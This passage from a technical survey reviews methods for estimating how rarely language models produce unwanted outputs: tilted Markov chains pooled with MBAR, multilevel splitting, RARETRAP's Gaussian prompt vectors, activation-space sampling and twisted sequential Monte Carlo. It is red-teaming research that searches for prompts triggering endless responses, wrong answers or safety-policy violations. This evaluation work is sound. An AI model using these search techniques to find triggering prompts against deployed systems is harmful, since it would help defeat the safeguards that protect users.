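Multiplying D(x) by p(x) gives the expected number of times that x appears in the whole pool. Each sample therefore gets the weight 1/D(x), its probability under p divided by its expected count. The estimates are

P̂ = Σ 1/D(x) over all triggering samples

Zⱼ = Σ exp(s(x)/Tⱼ)/D(x) over all samples

The normalising constants appear on both sides of the second equation, because D(x) depends on all of them. The sampler starts from a guess for the constants, computes D(x) for every sample, updates the constants from these values, and repeats until the constants stop changing. Samples drawn directly from p can be included by replacing exp(s/T) with 1 and setting their normalising constant to 1. With a single tilt and no direct samples, requiring the weights to sum to 1 gives Wu and Hilton's estimate again.

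In the matching-word example, suppose the pool has 1,000 samples from p and 1,000 from the tilted distribution, for which Z is 23.03. A mismatch has D = 1,043 and a match has D = 957,600. On average, the pool contains 957.6 matches, one of them from p. The estimate is then 957.6/957,600, or 0.1%.

Including direct samples also limits how much any one sample can add to the sum. D(x) is never smaller than the number of direct samples, so with 200,000 direct samples, no weight can exceed 1/200,000. With a single tilted chain, one unusually low-scoring sample can dominate the sum.

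MBAR works only if neighbouring tilts overlap, because if no samples have scores plausible under both, the data do not determine the ratio of their normalising constants. Dorman and colleagues measure overlap by the average probability that a sample from one tilt would belong to another, given its score and the composition of the pool, and they require at least 0.03 between neighbours. The estimate remains consistent when a chain's samples are correlated, but weighting the tilts by Nₖ is optimal only for uncorrelated samples.

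### Dorman and colleagues' experiment

Dorman and colleagues (ICML 2026) used this method to estimate how often TinyStories-8M writes the hard-to-read text described earlier. They kept the prompt fixed as the opening words of a story about a rhinoceros, and the chain changed only the 100-token completion. Their probabilities therefore reflect randomness in the model's output, whereas Wu and Hilton's reflect randomness in the prompt, a distinction Eshra and colleagues also make in their survey.

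The readability score is

4.71 × characters per word + 0.5 × words per sentence − 21.43

In a separate set of runs, the score was the completion's log-probability. For each score, the chains used suffix resampling at ten tilts towards high values and ten towards low ones. The researchers suggest choosing the strongest tilt based on the size of the most extreme scores, so if these are around 10, 1/T should go up to about 0.1. With stronger tilts, the chains often got stuck on a single extreme completion.

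Each tilt had 400,000 samples, for a total of eight million completions per score. Suffix resampling rewrote 50 tokens per step on average, so the chains generated about 400 million tokens. The researchers removed burn-in and stages that failed the convergence check, then added 200,000 direct samples, which gave MBAR about seven million completions. For comparison, they also drew 4.2 million complete texts directly from the model, using a nearly equal budget of about 420 million tokens.

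Direct sampling left many bins in the histogram's tails empty. The pooled estimate covered them and extended to probabilities many orders of magnitude lower. According to the summary for general readers, the chains found completions with properties that should occur only once in a hundred trillion samples. Finding one such completion by direct sampling would take about 12 million times as many completions as the chains generated. The conference presentation gives the improvement as 10⁸, which is roughly the ratio for finding ten such completions instead of one.

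These gains are for a very small model, but the number of tokens used is modest by industrial standards. Dorman and colleagues report using about 10⁹ tokens in total for their histograms. Google's Gemini models process that many in about two and a half seconds, at the rate of 10¹⁵ tokens a month that Google reports.

The method also reached further into the tails than direct sampling for four other prompts with different reading levels, except at the low end for one prompt, where the researchers suspect the tilts were badly chosen. They had used the same tilts for every prompt, and choosing them by hand would be impractical for a large collection of prompts.

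### Errors in the tails

To measure random error, Dorman and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole chains with replacement and recalculated the histogram each time. Resampling whole chains is the right choice because successive samples within a chain are correlated. In the tails, the resulting 96% confidence intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from direct sampling.

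But these intervals don't account for the bias from chains that are too short. Doubling the number of steps changed some estimates in the far tails by nearly their whole value. Across the histogram, the changes were about half the width of the confidence interval or slightly less. The true error may therefore be about twice as large as the interval suggests, and larger if every chain missed the same kind of text. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which is far more information than direct sampling provides there.

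### Repetitive text with high probability

For most text in the chains' samples, a higher readability score, which means the text is harder to read, went with a slightly lower probability under the model. The exception is the probable but repetitive "ru" completions mentioned earlier, which score so high because the formula counts each run of "ru" as one very long word. Nothing in the training data scored nearly as high as these completions.

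Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on simple repetition when it leaves the range of its training data. They propose counting repeated tokens during generation as a quick way to catch such text before it is complete. Because the tail of the distribution contains broken text as well as difficult prose, the estimated probability measures how often text gets an extreme score under the formula, and only partly how often the model produces difficult writing.

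### Using the same pool for other events

The weights depend on the score, not the event, so researchers can use one pool to estimate the probability of any event, including one they define later. This works well only if the pool covers the new event. Liu and colleagues tested two methods that learn to generate examples of a single event. The methods' estimates for the original event, a toxicity score of at least 5, were within 8% of the reference value. When they lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples, the estimates were about 60% too low. A pool of many tilts is less prone to this problem because it includes samples at intermediate scores.

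A researcher could extend Dorman and colleagues' results from one prompt to many by running a separate set of chains for each prompt and averaging the results. If p is a language model, a single chain could also run over the prompt and completion as one text, rewriting from a cut in either part. The weights would stay the same, but the frozen openings described earlier would be a more serious problem because the prompt always comes first.

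### Learning a sampling distribution instead

Importance sampling does not require a chain if a simpler distribution can produce the rare event often enough. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) learn such a distribution with the *cross-entropy method*. Their prompts are school mathematics problems built from nine templates, with about 100,000 versions of each. Each template has slots for names, objects and numbers, and sampling from p fills each slot uniformly at random. The rare event is that most of a model's K answers to the same question are wrong.

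The method starts from p and draws a batch of prompts. It finds the failures, weights them by p(x)/q(x), and moves each slot's probabilities towards the values that appear in those failures. After ten rounds, it mixes the learned distribution with 10% to 50% of p. This keeps every weight at most 10, so no single failure can dominate the estimate. Because the slots are independent, the weights can be computed exactly, without estimating a normalizing constant Z.

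This worked because the failures clustered on a few values. In one template, 82% of the errors by the open model gpt-oss-20b came from problems with the fraction 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors involved the number 35. In that second case, the method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. This was the largest gain across all combinations of model, template and settings, and the smallest was about 1, meaning no benefit. The standard errors were between 0.22% and 5.05% of the estimated failure rates, far smaller than the errors of Wu and Hilton's chain.

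But these failures were also much more common. The lowest failure rate Kim and colleagues estimated was about 1.7 in 10,000. Where they found no failures, they could give only an upper bound of 5.3 in a million. They also simulated repeated runs by drawing from 16 to 40 stored answers per question, so the standard errors leave out any error from the limited number of answers.

This version of the method is hard to start when events are much rarer, because it updates the sampling distribution using only the failures in each batch. If a batch contains none, the distribution stays the same. With a failure rate of one in a billion, ten batches of 100,000 prompts would contain a failure in only about one of every 1,000 runs. A Markov chain with a graded score can move toward triggers before it has found one. It can also represent slots that have to match, which a distribution with independent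 slots cannot.

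## The chain inside multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces the single long chain with a population of prompts, raises the score level L in stages, and runs a short chain at each stage to keep the population varied. It also doesn't need a trigger to start. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced one form of it, subset simulation, in 2001 to estimate the probability that engineering structures would fail.

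Stefan Webb, Tom Rainforth and colleagues brought splitting to neural networks in 2019, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They tested image classifiers and, according to Parulekar and Liu, moved the images with a random-walk chain in the input space. Most of the difficulty with text arises because tokens, unlike pixel values, cannot change by very small amounts.

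### One run, step by step

1. Draw N prompts from p and score them.
2. Set the level L at the score that the best fraction p₀ of the prompts reach.
3. Discard the prompts below L and copy the survivors until there are N prompts again.
4. Move the copies with a Markov chain that has the level set target at L, so that it rejects every candidate scoring below L.
5. Return to step 2 with the new population. Stop when at least a fraction p₀ of the population reaches the threshold for the event.

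If the level rose m − 1 times and n of the last N prompts trigger the behaviour, the estimate is

P̂ = p₀^(m−1) × n/N

The chain has less to do here than when it runs alone. The survivors of step 3 already follow the new target, apart from random error, because restricting p to scores above one level and then above a higher one gives the same distribution as restricting it to the higher one directly. The chain therefore needs no burn-in and only has to make the copies differ from each other. If the level set is split into separate groups of prompts, copying also roughly preserves each group's share, even when the chain cannot move between groups.

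Suppose P is 10⁻⁹, p₀ is 0.1 and N is 1,000. The estimate is then a product of nine factors of about 0.1. If each new population consists of the 100 survivors and nine further chain states from each, a run needs 1,000 + 8 × 900 = 8,200 scores.

The error of the product follows from the error of each factor. With N independent samples, the squared relative error of a share p₀ is (1 − p₀)/(p₀N), or 9/N here. Correlation among the samples multiplies this by 1 + c. The errors of the nine levels add up, so the squared relative error of P̂ is about

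81(1 + c)/N

With N = 1,000, the typical error is 28% if c = 0 and 57% if c = 3. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion prompts for an error of 28%. (The formula slightly overstates the error, because the first population is always independent.)

Choosing the levels from the population adds a small bias. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that this bias shrinks as 1/N, while the random error shrinks only as 1/√N, so the bias rarely matters for large populations.

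### Copies that stay alike

The value of c depends mostly on how far the chain moves the copies. If each survivor contributes ten successive chain states, and ρⱼ is the correlation between states j steps apart, then

c = 2 × Σ (1 − j/10) ρⱼ

with the sum running from j = 1 to 9. The table assumes that every accepted move produces a completely unrelated prompt.

| Acceptance rate | c | Typical error for P = 10⁻⁹, N = 1,000 |
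|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 28% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 58% |
| 5% | 7.5 | 83% |
| 2% | 8.4 | 87% |

Real moves do worse, because most accepted edits leave the prompt nearly unchanged. The formula also ignores correlation carried from one level to the next. If the copies never moved, the 1,000 prompts would contain 100 distinct ones after the first selection, ten after the second and one after the third.

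Running more chain steps reduces the error. At an acceptance rate of 5%, recording only every thirtieth state lowers c to about 0.5 and the error to 35%, but requires 217,000 scores instead of 8,200. That is still a tiny fraction of what plain sampling would need.

The acceptance rate falls as the level rises. With suffix resampling and prompts of a fixed length, the chain accepts a complete rewrite one time in ten at the first level and one time in 100 million at the eighth.

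The openings therefore come almost entirely from the first population. If openings never change and have no effect on the score, selection still leaves only about 20 of the 1,000 original openings among the triggering prompts after nine levels. If the behaviour requires an opening that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, there is a 90% chance that the first population doesn't contain it, and later levels cannot supply it.

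Single-token swaps can fail more completely. In the earlier example of two words drawn from 1,000, suppose the behaviour requires a match on one of ten particular words, which has probability 10⁻⁵. If the first level is "the words match", about one prompt in the first population of 1,000 reaches it. The algorithm copies that prompt 1,000 times, but single swaps cannot move the copies to another matching pair, so the run returns zero unless the first population already contained a trigger. That happens 1% of the time, which is also how often plain sampling of 1,000 prompts finds a trigger.

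### Tied scores

Step 2 assumes that exactly a fraction p₀ of the prompts reach the new level. This is true for continuous scores, but many scores for text are whole numbers, such as a response's length in tokens, so several prompts can share the score at the cutoff.

The size of the error is easy to compute for the earlier example of 20 tokens, each suitable with probability 1/2. Suppose the score is the number of suitable tokens, and each level is the score of the 100th best prompt out of 1,000. The table gives the expected shares.

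| Current level | Next level | Share that reaches it | Share the algorithm records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13.2% | 10% |
| 13 | 15 | 15.7% | 10% |
| 15 | 16 | 28.6% | 10% |
| 16 | 17 | 21.8% | 10% |
| 17 | 18 | 15.6% | 10% |

After these five levels the recorded probability is 10⁻⁵, but the true probability of a score of at least 18 is 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is 20 times too low. The error grows once the level reaches 19. Only 4.8% of prompts that score at least 19 score 20, so the 100th best prompt almost always scores 19 again. The level stops rising, and the algorithm multiplies its estimate by 0.1 at each pass without getting closer to the event.

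Counting the kept prompts fixes both problems. The sampler keeps every prompt that reaches the new level and records the actual share, 13.2% in the first row. If the level would not rise, the sampler raises it to the next higher score in the population. Alternatively, the sampler can attach a random number to each prompt, treat it as part of the chain's state, and use it to break ties.

Eshra and colleagues record a fixed 10% per level and acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates. In one test setting, the successive length thresholds were 275, 275, 312, 569, 626 and then the cap of 20,003 tokens, so the second threshold was no higher than the first. They report no probability for that run. Their formula would have given at most 10⁻⁵, whereas the same model with a larger random vector gave 3.3 × 10⁻³.

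### Behaviours without a gradual score

A yes-or-no behaviour is the extreme case of ties. If a prompt scores 1 when it triggers the behaviour and 0 otherwise, there are no intermediate levels, and splitting reduces to plain sampling. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because the random numbers contain no information about which prompts are close to triggering the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues build a gradual score from labelled examples. For language models, they use Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether a response violates a safety policy. They average its last layer's internal state over the response, compress the result to 64 numbers, and take the position along the direction of greatest variation as the score. A high score is not the same event as a violation, so they correct the estimate:

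P(violation) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score high. Both come from the labelled examples.

The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The error depended heavily on the choice of score. A distance measure that had worked well on images of digits gave an error of 57% on the language-model data. The correction also did not transfer to a second collection of prompts, where reusing the old precision and recall gave an error of about 42%. Recomputing them reduced the error to 2.9%.

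These events were rare only because Wang and colleagues multiplied the violation rate in the recorded attempts, 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of hostile users, such as one in 1,000. They therefore had many labelled violations from which to learn a score, whereas a researcher studying a behaviour that almost never occurs would have few or none. The method also works on internal states, not token edits, so a chain over prompts could use its score but would still need its own proposal.

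Wang and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 95%, the estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability. The proof assumes that the recorded shares are not too high on average. The result limits only overestimation, so it gives a lower bound on how common the behaviour is. Ties that make the recorded shares too low satisfy the assumption, and a run that misses most of the triggers may satisfy it too.

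### RARETRAP: moving a Gaussian vector

Two methods from 2026 keep the splitting algorithm but avoid moving on tokens. RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, gives the chain a vector z of 200 independent Gaussian numbers. A fixed map turns z into a prompt with 40 positions. For position i it computes

eᵢ = μ + C^½ Q Rᵢ z

and chooses the token whose embedding is nearest to eᵢ. Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the token embeddings of a small "surrogate" model, and Q and Rᵢ are random matrices drawn once and then held fixed. The model under study receives the resulting text and needs no relation to the surrogate.

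The chain shifts each of the 200 numbers by a small random amount and applies the two-stage test described earlier, first against the Gaussian density and then against the level. Because the density of z is known, the sampler never has to compute the probability of a prompt. It needs only the model's responses, so it works through a commercial interface.

Each run first tests 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 of them trigger the behaviour. Otherwise it continues with N = 1,000, p₀ = 0.1 and 900 new responses per level. The sampler adjusts its steps towards an acceptance rate of 30%. If every accepted move gave an unrelated prompt, this rate would correspond to a c of about 3.2 in the table above. The table below lists the estimated probability that a response reaches 20,000 tokens, for prompts built from the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B.

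| Model | Estimated probability | Responses used |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 200 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9.0% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 1,900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93% | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
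| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.034% | 3,700 |

Most of these events are far more common than those in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, so splitting reduces the number of responses needed only modestly. For the last row, the error formula with c = 3.2 gives a typical error of about 35%. Plain sampling would need roughly 24,000 responses to match that error, about seven times as many as splitting.

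The percentages also don't describe what users would see. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that lie near random points in a small model's embedding space, with the same distribution over tokens at every position. A high percentage means that a model tends not to stop when it receives this kind of artificial text. Changing the surrogate changes what the percentage measures. With prompts built from its own embeddings, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 reaches 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time, compared with 0.93% in the table. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models only under the same surrogate and settings.

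The provider's systems also affect the results. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the estimate for that model describes the model and its filter together. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the cap, hidden reasoning used all the tokens and the user would have seen no text. These two models also sampled their responses at random, so their estimates combine chance in the prompt with chance in the response. The open models always chose the most probable token.

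Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four settings where both were feasible. The averages over five runs all fell within plain sampling's 95% confidence intervals, and the researchers claim accuracy only in the range where both methods are feasible. Single runs can be much less accurate. When they raised the length threshold for Qwen3-14B from 20,000 to 32,768 tokens, the estimate rose from 0.39% to 0.76%. If both runs used the same map, the higher threshold cannot have raised the true probability, so at least one estimate was far from the true value.

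For Qwen3-14B, the length thresholds went from 330 tokens to 562 and then to 20,000. Once a response fails to end at a normal length, it tends to run to whatever limit the experimenter sets. Length is therefore a gradual score only among fairly ordinary responses. Splitting works here because prompts that produce somewhat longer responses are closer to producing endless ones.

### GA-AMLS: moving activations

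Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, runs the chain on the model's last internal activation before the logits instead of on the prompt. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the event occurs when this margin reaches zero. Computing the margin takes only the model's final step, so each evaluation needs far less computation than a full run.

Nobody knows the distribution of activations that p induces, so Parulekar and Liu approximate it from 65,536 activations of ordinary prompts. They transform these so that the coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, then treat each coordinate as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The chain takes Langevin steps with an acceptance test, using the gradient of the fitted distribution, not the score. This gradient pulls activations back towards typical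 values, while the rising levels push them towards the event.

Each run has a population of 2,000, keeps the best 40% or so at each level and runs the chain for 900 steps from every copy. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ then takes about 23 levels and 41 million score evaluations.

### Scoring estimates of zero

The test used the same models, prompt distributions and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton's benchmark. For the rarest targets, both token-space methods, the Markov chain and independent-token gradient sampling, frequently found no trigger and returned zero. Instead of applying Wu and Hilton's fitted correction, Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates, including the zeros, with a new loss:

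loss = P^(α−2) × ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = P to t = P̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura-Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalises an estimate m times too high as much as one m times too low. The loss is then 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), or about 3 for a factor of 10 and 16 for a factor of 100. The average losses with α = 1.5 were as follows.

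| Method | Samples | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | Prompts | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Independent-token gradient sampling | Prompts | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | Activations | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | Activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

QLD, another method from Wu and Hilton's paper, splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different activations, treating the parts as independent. It never returned zero but usually overestimated. QLD therefore did better than GA-AMLS on all three models with α = 2, which penalizes underestimates much more.

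The large gap between the two token-space methods and the other two needs careful interpretation, because the penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε and the methods had unequal budgets. At the value of ε used in the table, an estimate of zero adds a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. A larger ε would shrink both figures. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS took 408 seconds per target and the Markov chain took 132, and GA-AMLS used roughly 40 times as many arithmetic operations. A token chain with 40 times as many steps would presumably return fewer zeros. Even the best loss in the table, 17, is poor in absolute terms. A method that is always wrong by a factor of about 110 would have the same loss, though a few very bad estimates probably account for much of the 17.

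### A chain that mixes on the wrong target

Poor mixing does not cause those bad estimates. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, scores within a level became uncorrelated after about 9 to 13 steps, far fewer than the 900 available. With c near zero, the error formula predicts a random error of about 13% at 10⁻⁹, and repeated runs for the same target agreed closely. In every setting they tested, run-to-run variation accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. Across targets, the standard deviations of that logarithm corresponded to factors from 5 to more than 1,000.

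The fitted distribution explains at least the worst underestimates. Parulekar and Liu varied the thickness of its tails for 12 target tokens, using prompts of hexadecimal characters. With their usual setting, the estimate for one token was at least 1,000 times too low. The same happened for six tokens with thinner tails and for 11 with a Gaussian. It happened for none when all coordinates shared the same heavy tail. But choosing the tails this way requires knowing the correct values for at least some targets.

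Some activations the chain visits may also correspond to no prompt, and the algorithm does not detect this. Because the chain visits activations rather than prompts, researchers cannot use GA-AMLS to see what a triggering prompt looks like. The method also handles only events that depend on the next token, because a behaviour that unfolds over a whole response is not a function of one final activation.

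### Learning a guide instead of moving copies

Another way around slow local moves is to generate each rare prompt from left to right with the help of a guide. Let ψ(a) be the probability, under p, that a prompt beginning with the tokens a will trigger the behaviour once it is complete. Suppose the sampler draws the next token v with probability

p(v|a) × ψ(a, v)/ψ(a)

When we multiply these probabilities over the whole prompt, every ψ cancels except the first and the last. The last ψ is 1 for a trigger and 0 otherwise, and the first, for an empty prompt, is P. The product is p(x)/P for triggering prompts, which is exactly the level set target. In the example of two matching words, the guide would leave the first word unrestricted and force the second to match it, so it would produce "cat cat" and "dog dog" equally often without any chain.

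Nobody knows ψ exactly, so it has to be learned. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains *twist functions* that estimate, at each token, the expected future value of a score. The sampler extends many unfinished texts in parallel, copies the promising ones, and uses weights to correct for errors in the twist functions.

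Rare events make the guide hard to train. *Foresight* (2026) points out that guides for simulated physical systems are usually trained on ordinary simulations, which contain almost no successes. It instead starts simulations from the rare state and reads them backwards. This requires dynamics that look the same in both directions, which left-to-right text generation does not have.

Raising the level in stages could provide the missing examples, because a guide for one level can generate training data for the next. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu, Brian Summa and Zizhan Zheng, August 2026) combines multilevel estimation with twisted sampling. Eshra and colleagues class it with methods for events that arise from chance in the model's output, but the derivation above also applies to prompts if p generates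 them from left to right.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tried a simpler guide that required no training. The method generated short continuations of each unfinished text and measured how probable the target token became, but it did not consistently beat plain sampling. When Liu and colleagues reused samples from twisted sampling for a lower toxicity threshold, they found that a guide suits only the event it was built for.

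When multilevel splitting uses suffix resampling, a guided model can also generate the new endings. The acceptance ratio is then the one given earlier for endings that come from a different model.
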